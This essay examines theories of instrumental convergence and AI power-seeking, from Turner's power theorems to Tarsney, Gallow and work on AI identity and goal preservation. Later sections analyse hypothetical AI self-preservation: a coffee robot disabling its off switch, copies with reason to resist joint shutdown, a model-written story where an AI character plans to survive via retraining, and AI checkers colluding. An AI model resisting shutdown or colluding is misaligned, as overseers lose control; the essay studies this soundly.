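Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something about goals instead of guessing, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their measure of the power an agent has in a situation s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

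R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, including R(s). The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later, which was 0.9 in the example of the key and the door. E is the average over the ways of assigning rewards that we think the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns only the future, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

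Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a garden, and the right door leads to a hallway, from which the agent can go on to a library, a kitchen or a workshop. Wherever it ends up, it stays forever. We don't know what the agent likes, so we draw the value of each of the four places independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

From the hallway, the agent's best plan is to go to the room it values most and stay there. If that room is worth M per step, the future rewards add up to γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM / (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves M, so the hallway's power is the average value of the best of its three rooms. The best of k such draws averages k / (k + 1), so the hallway's power is 3/4. Just inside the left door, with only the garden ahead, the agent's power is 1/2.

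If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it goes right with probability 3/4, because each of the four places is equally likely to be the best and three of them are behind the right door. This would be true for any continuous distribution of values, not just a uniform one.

The result depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. If it sees no difference between the library, the kitchen and the workshop, there are only two outcomes and it goes right half the time. If it cares which of nine flower beds in the garden it ends up beside, there are nine outcomes on the left and three on the right, and it goes left with probability 9/12.

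| Outcomes as the agent divides them | Power on the left | Power on the right | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden; library, kitchen, workshop | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Garden; indoors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nine flower beds; library, kitchen, workshop | 9/10 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The building is the same in every row, so it doesn't by itself determine which door gives more power. That also depends on which differences matter to the agent, and these could vary between minds with different concepts.

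Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require the values to be independent. Any four different values, such as 10, 4, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value is behind the right door. More generally, if one option offers everything another does, after relabelling the outcomes, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger option as the smaller one. Since a system that is switched off usually has only one possible future, the researchers concluded that most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

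### Agents that don't choose the best option

Those theorems are about agents that always choose optimally, which no real system does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed this assumption in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022). Let θ be whatever determines the agent's choice, such as the list of values it assigns to the four places. An agent is retargetable from left to right if there is a rearrangement φ that turns every θ that makes it favour the left into one that makes it favour the right:

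if P(left | θ) > P(right | θ), then P(right | φθ) > P(left | φθ)

For an agent that picks the best place, φ can swap the garden's value with the library's. If the agent was going left, the garden had the highest value, and the swap moves that value behind the right door. Swapping with the kitchen or the workshop would also work, and the three swaps never produce the same list. Each list that sends the agent left therefore corresponds to three lists of its own that send it right. So at least three times as many lists send the agent right as left, which matches the example, where 18 send it right and 6 send it left.

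The condition is much weaker than optimality. An agent that always went to the worst place would also go right in 18 of the 24 cases. One that chose at random among the places it found good enough would go right three quarters of the time on average. But an agent that turned left out of habit wouldn't meet the condition, because rearranging its values wouldn't change what it did.

Retargetability therefore describes how an agent makes decisions, but it leaves out beliefs, desires and subgoals, so it is a promising condition for a mind unlike ours. If a system's behaviour follows its values, and we can rearrange those values freely, options that lead to more outcomes have an advantage. We would still have to show that a particular system meets the condition, and that the rearrangements we count are values it could plausibly have had.

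### Useful for many goals, or pursued by many agents?

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence says that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he would probably fail.

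Arbital's definition avoids part of this problem because it is based on the best overall policy, which already accounts for costs and competing values, as the $20,000 ticket example shows. But it describes a population of possible goals, and Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from such a population.

He gives an example in which he can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a robber. Now add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three of the four acts are crimes, so three quarters of the ways of rearranging these values would make a crime his best option. This is the same arithmetic as in the two-door example, and we can learn almost nothing from it about what he will do.

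Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks this is also true of an AI with some ability to learn values and a reasonable training environment. He adds that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. He is right that rearrangements are not probabilities. But his example draws on human upbringing, and an AI might understand what we value without valuing it. Thorstad also says that a superintelligence could reliably conclude that it would be better to shut itself down than to disempower humanity. His optimism here also rests on an assumption about the mind, because that conclusion would affect what the superintelligence did only if it cared about what was better in our sense.

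His other objection uses a case much like the flower beds. Suppose we replace the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between states, and in each one it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Either we accept this, in which case we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or we say that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one state and in another.

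The second answer is surely right, but it leaves the theorems with much less force. They count every rearrangement equally, including those that assign great value to counting the 14th sheep and none to counting the 15th. If we exclude such rearrangements because no likely agent would have those values, we are using knowledge about likely agents, and we could ask why we shouldn't also use such knowledge about shutdown.

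Thorstad also points out that an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense without harming anyone. For example, an agent that wanted to save the whales would try to put itself in a better position to save them. To show that convergence is catastrophic, we would have to show that many agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

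### Options that no measure of power can rank

Perhaps a better measure of power would predict an agent's choices without any knowledge of its final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that such prediction has limits. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in situations with a finite number of outcomes. He describes an agent's options in a given position as the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability.

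To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utilities at random. He assumes only that the draw doesn't favour any outcome over another, doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He then compares four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
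|---|---|
| All the lotteries that the other offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| All those lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to take it as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | More likely than not to take it |

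The second row is the strongest. An agent with that kind of advantage can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will accept a small enough risk to gain this advantage. Money or energy might work like this if they helped with every possible goal, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

The third row shows why having more options doesn't always help. Suppose that going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. One gives A a 1/3 chance and B a 1/2 chance, and the other gives A a 1/6 chance and B a 2/3 chance. C has a 1/6 chance in both. The first of these is the lottery from going up with A and B swapped, so going down offers a relabeled copy of that lottery plus one more. But compared with going up, both lotteries shift probability from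 A to B, so an agent that prefers A goes up and an agent that prefers B goes down. The two preferences are equally likely.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs that none of the four comparisons covers. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can settle them. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent can choose between two kinds of influence. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it give one outcome a 1/4 chance, leaving each of the others with a 1/12 chance.

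An agent that is easy to please may find one outcome terrible (0) and the other nine excellent (1). The veto is worth 1 to this agent, because it can rule out the terrible outcome, and the boost is worth 11/12. An agent that is hard to please may find one outcome excellent and the other nine terrible. The veto is then worth 1/9 and the boost 1/4. So we can't say which position gives a random agent more of the power it wants until we know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please. A measure could rank the veto above the boost, or the reverse, but it wouldn't reliably predict what agents choose.

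Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be worth more to the agent, whether it was easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If a superintelligence had a good chance of acquiring such power, and didn't already expect to get most of what it wanted, we could predict without knowing its final goals that it would be tempted. We could predict much less in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

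An agent can also have Tarsney's kind of power without reducing anyone else's. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to whatever another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Which tendencies survive if desires are random?

Gallow asks a similar question about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. The draws are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Sia then does whatever has the highest expected utility.

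If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, this makes her equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. A reader of an earlier draft objected that we should instead ask whether plans that include a step such as improving technology are more likely to be best than plans that don't. In the two-door example, any two of the four places are equally likely to be the better one, yet the agent goes right three times out of four. In discussion of the draft, Gallow said that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that any objection should be to the way he spread probability over desires.

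He does find three biases. When there are more than two options, Sia tends to choose those that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the ways things might turn out, and averages tend to be unremarkable. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad for her, and so more likely to be the best on the list. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to:

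√(P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²)

Each P is the probability of one way things could turn out. A certain outcome gives 1, and four equally likely outcomes give 1/2. The effect can be small. In an example from Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect also isn't a bias towards survival, because if Sia is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life would.

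Another bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and must take one, which ends the game. If she settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, nine of her ten possible plans begin by turning down the first prize, so she will probably wait. This is the two-door example with more doors, and it partly answers the reader's objection.

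Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, and changing her desires now would settle which one she chooses. If she keeps her desires, she can get whichever outcome she prefers. Even if she cares about the change itself, she is comparing one possible future in which her desires have changed with the better of two in which they haven't. If the values she assigns to these three futures are random and independent, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

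Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her own mind would delay the milk. Some people think such improvements would have only small downsides for a superintelligence, but Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't call it small without assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems too strong, because a superintelligence may need less time and energy than we do to build a machine, whatever it wants, though we can't say how much it would mind using them.

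Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they treat outcomes differently. Tarsney reasons that an agent that stays on could do nothing, with roughly the same results as being switched off. Staying on therefore offers everything that being switched off does, and usually more. Gallow lets Sia care about which choice she makes as well as what it leads to, so being switched off and choosing to do nothing can have different values for her. In the two-door example, Tarsney's assumption is like adding a second entrance to the garden behind the right door, which leaves no agent with a reason to go left. But an agent that cares which door it takes to the garden may still prefer the left one.

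## Do survival, resources and other familiar categories carry over to a mind with different concepts?

People usually describe a superintelligence's instrumental goals in human words such as survival, resources and technology. In the two-door example, the agent's chance of going right depended on how it divided up the outcomes, although the building stayed the same. A mind with very different concepts could divide up the whole world in ways we wouldn't recognise. It might pursue things we have no word for, and survival, resources and technology might not match any of its goals.

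### A house in the tenth century

Suppose you asked someone in the tenth century how people a thousand years later would cool their houses. She would understand the problem and might have good ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the house. She wouldn't think of air conditioning, however clever she was, because it depends on facts she doesn't know about pressure, temperature and electricity. Even if you showed her an exact drawing of an air conditioner, she would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

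In the terms of Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, people today are strongly uncontainable from her point of view. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. This is worse than facing a chess computer that always beats you. You can't predict all of its moves, because then you could play as well as it does, but you know the rules and can see that you have lost.

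How uncontainable an agent is depends on the domain. No intelligence can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses using only legal moves. We also know enough chemistry to be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Surprises are more likely in human psychology, because it is complicated and people have often found unexpected ways to influence one another.

The tenth-century observer would also struggle to say what the parts of the plan were for, even with the whole plan in front of her, and she could name the wrong instrumental goal. An air conditioner cools a room by moving heat outside, and it drips water because moisture from the air condenses on its cold parts. She knows that water cools things, so if she saw the dripping water and felt the hot air outside, she might guess that the water is the means and the hot air is a side effect.

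If she had a working machine, she could correct her mistake without learning any physics. She would find that the room stayed cool when she carried the water away but not when she blocked the hot air, so the cooling must depend on "the hot wind". We could probably identify some of a superintelligence's means in the same way, before we had the concepts to understand them. But her test requires a machine that is already running, and we would rather understand a superintelligence's plan before it acts.

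### How much does "resources" predict?

Bostrom thinks we can predict the general kinds of things a superintelligence would pursue, but not its specific actions. On this view, we can expect it to acquire resources without knowing which ones or how. The example of the tenth-century observer seems to support him, because she would have been right to predict that people in the twentieth century would want resources.

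However, she would probably have been thinking of land, timber, grain and silver, not uranium or radio frequencies. If we say her prediction covers these too because they help people get what they want, then it covers anything that does, and she has predicted only that people will pursue useful things. That is true of any agent that reasons about means, whatever it does.

| What "resources" covers | What would show that the prediction was wrong |
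|---|---|
| Land, metals and oil | The agent pursues its goals without trying to get these |
| Matter, space, time and free energy | The agent pursues its goals without trying to get more of any of these |
| Whatever helps the agent | Nothing, if the agent pursues means at all |

The second row is Bostrom's own list. Free energy is energy available to do work, and he argues that advanced technology could turn these basic resources to almost any purpose. An agent could use them to run its mind faster or to build defences and backup systems. This is a real prediction, and the one that matters most to us, because we need the same sunlight and land. But Bostrom adds that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient ways to collect or convert them, or whose rivals have already claimed them.

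The second row is safer than the first because it relies on physics rather than on a list of things people happen to use. Although we have much better evidence for our physics than the tenth-century observer had for hers, she would also have been confident that hers was right.

"Better technology" is harder to define. Bostrom gives the example of the Luddites, handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made cloth more efficiently but made the weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good reasons to resist them. He concludes that we have to judge a technology's costs and benefits by a particular agent's final values and social setting. But if "better" means "better for this agent's goals", the prediction becomes more like the last row of the table.

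One way to test whether a category fits an agent's goal is to offer the agent a substitute. Suppose a factory owner is building a wind turbine. If she stops when someone guarantees her the same power from a gas plant, "electricity" describes what she wanted well. If she carries on, she may want something narrower, such as clean electricity, or she may not trust the supplier. Similarly, if a superintelligence that was collecting sunlight would accept other forms of energy instead, "energy" would describe its instrumental goal well, whether or not it had a concept like ours.

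### Translating a goal into a new ontology

An agent's concepts can also change as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious which states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

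An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximize the reward it receives through a fixed input channel, and this goal stays the same however its picture of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and because the agent might interfere with the channel.

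He therefore looks for a way to translate the goal. For every state in the new ontology, the agent needs to know which states in the old one it corresponds to, and with what probability. It can then work out the utility of each new state:

U(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state)

The difficulty is finding the right probabilities. De Blanc's method ignores what the states are called and compares how the two models behave. It looks for a translation in each direction, from new states to old and from old states to new, that meets two requirements as closely as possible:

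1. The agent should be able to translate a new state into an old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The same should work in the other direction.
2. States that correspond to each other should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

The method measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It searches for the translations with the smallest total divergence.

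De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new second place matched the old second place, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle place was about equally likely to be either of those two. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1, and everywhere else had a utility of 0, as we would expect.

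This is a very small example. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same.

Even so, the corridor shows a difference between goals and means. Suppose the agent also assigns values to the places along the way, as the robots did in the key-and-door example. The right end is worth 1, and each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.9. The agent could translate these values along with its goal, or it could translate only the goal and recalculate the other values.

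| Place in the new corridor | Value translated from the old corridor | Value worked out again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 (right end) | 1 | 1 |

The translated values still lead the agent the right way, but they make the places on the left look closer to the goal than they are. They could also mislead the agent if it learned of a passage straight from the left end to the right end. From the second place, it could then reach the right end in two steps by going back and taking the passage, but the translated values would lead it to go on, which takes three.

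Once a planning agent knows what its final goal means in its new concepts, it can work out new instrumental goals from its new model of the world, so it doesn't need to translate the old ones. We should therefore expect an agent's instrumental goals to change more than its final goals when its concepts change, and some instrumental goals may have no counterpart.

An instrumental goal can disappear when people's concepts change, even if their actions stay the same. In the eighteenth century, for example, many chemists thought that ore became metal by absorbing phlogiston from burning charcoal. A smelter who believed this would heat ore with charcoal to add phlogiston, whereas a modern smelter does it to remove oxygen. Both want to make metal, but the goal of adding phlogiston has gone because phlogiston doesn't exist. If a superintelligence understands the world much better than we do, some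 of the instrumental goals we attribute to it may also depend on things that don't exist. We could then predict its actions correctly and still be wrong about their purpose.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn the concepts of a more capable system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

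Their method assumes that AlphaZero has something like instrumental goals. Its final aim is always to get the best result it can, but a plan for a particular position has more specific aims along the way, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. The researchers assumed that plans for similar positions would share such aims and therefore involve similar concepts.

They represented each concept as a vector v, which is a list of numbers that picks out a pattern of activity in one layer of the network. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had explored, and looked for a v that satisfied this condition at every step:

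v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

z is the network's activity at that step, and the product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. If AlphaZero was trying to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors may satisfy the condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to keep the concept as simple as possible.

Two filters then removed most of these concepts:

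- **Can another system learn it?** The researchers chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that found the right move in fewer than 20% of positions involving the concept. They trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. The requirement that the student should not already know the concept led them to discard 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

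Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both filters. The first filter also removed concepts that weaker versions of AlphaZero already knew, so people might still be able to learn some of the others.

Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

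| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because only four grandmasters took part and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves than usual. A comparison group that studied puzzles on other themes would have helped rule this out.

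One of the puzzles shows what such a concept can involve. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same central square. In one continuation, White later gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces and is better because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable; without that advance, White would be lost. Getting the pawn to advance therefore looks like an instrumental goal, and if the pawn had already been there, we would expect AlphaZero to move the bishop straight to its final square.

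So people can learn to recognise some means that no human player would have thought of, but they may still find these means hard to describe. Schut and colleagues described this concept only tentatively, and the grandmaster who had studied it called a related idea useful but "not natural".

Chess also makes it unusually easy for grandmasters to learn from AlphaZero, because they share a board, pieces and rules. A grandmaster who doesn't see the point of a move can play out the moves that follow and check whether it works. The tenth-century observer can't check a drawing of an air conditioner this way.

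### Would other minds form the same concepts?

The best reason to expect a superintelligence to share many of our concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. According to this hypothesis, many different kinds of mind would learn certain concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for any mind of realistic size to track. But a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of what the air will do to things around it. Any mind that had to deal with gases would benefit from knowing these numbers, whatever its goals.

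If this is right, ontological crises may be milder than they seem. De Blanc's agent would no longer treat atoms as basic objects, but it could still find temperature in its quantum model because temperature remains a useful summary. Energy would also be a good candidate for a shared concept.

Some of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. As a rough proxy for the number of concepts, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions of the network's activity needed to represent positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In the two layers with the clearest difference, AlphaZero's games needed only about 5% and 3% more directions. This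 doesn't show how much the two sets of concepts overlap, but they seem to be similar in size.

Evidence from another chess program is less encouraging. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. Their best method was about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, which is not much better than guessing. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes more alien in its deeper layers.

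That conclusion goes further than the results. The last layers of such a network turn the output of earlier layers into a move, so information about the centre may be harder to read there simply because the network no longer uses it. Failing to find human concepts also doesn't show that the network has alien ones instead.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in random places. They report that classifiers trained on ordinary chess lost 10% to 20% of their accuracy, although with their best method accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They think this suggests that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network's play also falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, so it may tell us little about a system that can cope with unfamiliar situations.

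A more basic objection is that concepts depend on what we use them for. "Weed" is a useful word for a gardener, but nothing about the plants themselves makes them weeds. Agents with different purposes might therefore form different concepts. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that agents with different final goals would still need many of the same means, and so would benefit from many of the same concepts. That may be true, but it relies on instrumental convergence and so already assumes that the familiar categories of instrumental goal carry over, which means we can't use shared concepts to show that they do.

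All this evidence also comes from a game that people invented. We can reasonably expect a superintelligence to have something like our concepts of temperature, energy and distance, which summarise physical facts that affect almost everything. We can be less sure that it would share our concept of a resource, because what counts as one depends on what the agent can do with it.

### What would it be preserving?

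"Survival" may be the hardest category to carry over, because what counts as survival depends on what the agent is. We rarely have to ask what a person is, because a person's body, mind and desires usually stay together.

What survival means for an AI system can depend on what we count as the individual. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares such systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Each tree seems to be an individual, because you can cut it down without felling the others, but the whole grove can also count as a single organism. Similarly, we could think of an AI system as a single conversation, as all the conversations that run on the same weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), or as a family of models that a company keeps updating under one name.

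The thing that survives could also be a character. The same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and a sneaky one in another. Kulveit thinks that developers could also move a character to different weights by training another model to behave the same way. So a character can probably survive the loss of its original weights.

Each of these gives self-preservation a different meaning:

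| What the agent preserves | What it would resist | What it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | Anyone ending that process | The deletion of all other copies |
| The weights | Anyone deleting or changing them | The end of any particular conversation |
| A character | Training that changes its personality | A move to another model |
| A final goal | Anything that leaves nobody to pursue the goal | Replacement by a different system with the same goal |

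These differences matter for safety. Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write stories about AI identity. In one, an AI character suggests that a user save their conversations and train a freely available model on them, so that the character can live on elsewhere. Security measures that prevent the theft of a model's weights would not stop such a plan, though the story shows only that a model can describe one.

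Bostrom thinks that, for software agents, keeping the same goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. An agent that can move to another computer or copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine. He therefore suggests telling the processes in a "functional soup" of such agents apart by their final values, in which case keeping those values would be a key part of what survival means.

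The coffee robot shows how this could work. Securing itself against the off switch was worth 9, and not doing so was worth 5, because half the time someone would switch it off before it got the coffee. If its owner keeps a spare robot that takes over when the first is switched off and delivers the coffee with probability b, not securing itself is worth 5 + 5b. When b is more than 0.8, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. It needed something to fetch the coffee, and staying on was one way to ensure that. If the spare fetched tea instead, the robot would still secure itself.

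Copies make a similar difference. Suppose that n copies of the robot set out for the same coffee, that only one has to arrive, and that someone switches each of them off half the time, independently of the others. If none of them secures itself, the plan is worth 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ):

| Number of copies | Value if no copy secures itself | Value if one copy does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 |
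| 3 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 9 |

With four copies, none of them has a reason to protect itself. But if a single switch controls all four, the extra copies don't help. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 again, and disabling it is worth 9. An observer who tested one copy at a time would see no sign of self-preservation, even though the copies would have a reason to resist being switched off together. To find out whether such a system is trying to survive, we would have to test how it responds to a threat to everything that could achieve its goal.

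This still assumes that the copies share a goal. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that training can group AI systems together whether or not they have the same weights. For example, two copies of a model could work on different parts of a maths problem and receive a reward only if their combined work solved it. Or two different models could take turns in a conversation and be trained as a single player. In both cases, training would favour behaviour that helps the whole group.

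To know whose instrumental goal an action serves, it may therefore be better to ask whose success it contributes to than which model produced it. This question also affects safety plans that set AI systems against each other, for example by having one check another's work. Kulveit suggests trying to make your right hand fight your left with toothpicks. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands, and two AI systems may be less independent than they look for the same reason. The question is already practical, since a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together on a cyberattack in July 2026.

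### Does an agent have to keep its goals?

If survival means keeping the same goals, an agent protects itself only if it has a reason to keep them. Bostrom argues that it usually does, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that he is mistaken.

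Their argument depends on distinguishing means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence are about means-rationality, because they are supposed to apply to agents with any final goals. But an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has. So, they argue, means-rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

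Suppose an engineer offers to change the coffee robot's goal from coffee to tea before it sets out. If the robot agrees, it will want tea and go to get some. It never wants something while refusing to take the means to it. This fits the usual account of instrumental incoherence, on which a person who intends an end but not the means can become coherent again by either taking the means or giving up the end.

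The best reply is that the robot has to decide before its goal changes, while it still wants coffee and can foresee that agreeing will lead to tea. If it values coffee at 10 and tea at 0, refusing is worth 10 and agreeing is worth 0. An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal will therefore refuse. It doesn't need an extra rule to preserve its goals, because the process that makes it fetch coffee also makes it turn down the engineer.

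A reader of the paper objected that the dispute may be partly about the word "goal". Gandhi cared about avoiding murder and didn't just happen to have it as a goal. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he can see that people would die. The reader is worried about AI systems that care about something in this way, whether or not we call it a goal. One of the philosophers has since said that the name "timing problem", left over from an earlier draft, is misleading because timing isn't the real issue.

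Southan, Ward and Semler may well be right that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational in the sense they discuss. But to predict what an AI will do, we need to know how it chooses. The reply describes a kind of agent that would resist, but not every capable agent has to choose that way. If the robot instead scored each option by the goal it would have afterwards, agreeing would score as high as refusing, provided that it would value tea at 10 and was as sure of getting tea as coffee. If tea were easier to get, the robot would even have a reason to ask the engineer for the change.

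## What if the system has no stable final goals?

Suppose the engineer changes the coffee robot's goal every morning, from delivering coffee on Monday to tea on Tuesday and the post on Wednesday. After delivering the coffee on Monday, the robot could spend the evening charging its battery. If it cares only about that day's goal, it has no reason to charge, because it has already delivered the coffee. If it also wants to succeed at whatever the engineer asks for next, charging is an ordinary instrumental goal. People similarly save for retirement without knowing what they will want when they are old.

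So an agent whose goals shift can still have instrumental goals, as long as we specify which goal each one serves and when the agent has that goal. The concept is harder to apply if there is no further goal, or if the further goal exists only in an observer's description.

### Judging a system by what it achieves

Nothing in Bostrom's alien system clearly works like beliefs and desires, so it is hard to say where its final goal would be. He suggests that motivations may belong to an agent only if they have a working connection to how it makes decisions. For example, a file containing the words "fetch coffee" isn't a goal of a robot that never reads the file. But this condition doesn't tell us what to look for in a system without desires.

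In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong avoids the problem by judging an agent on whether it can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations, regardless of whether its inner process fits some definition of intelligence. This assumes that the agent has goals, which he admits is hard to determine, so he offers an informal test. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals.

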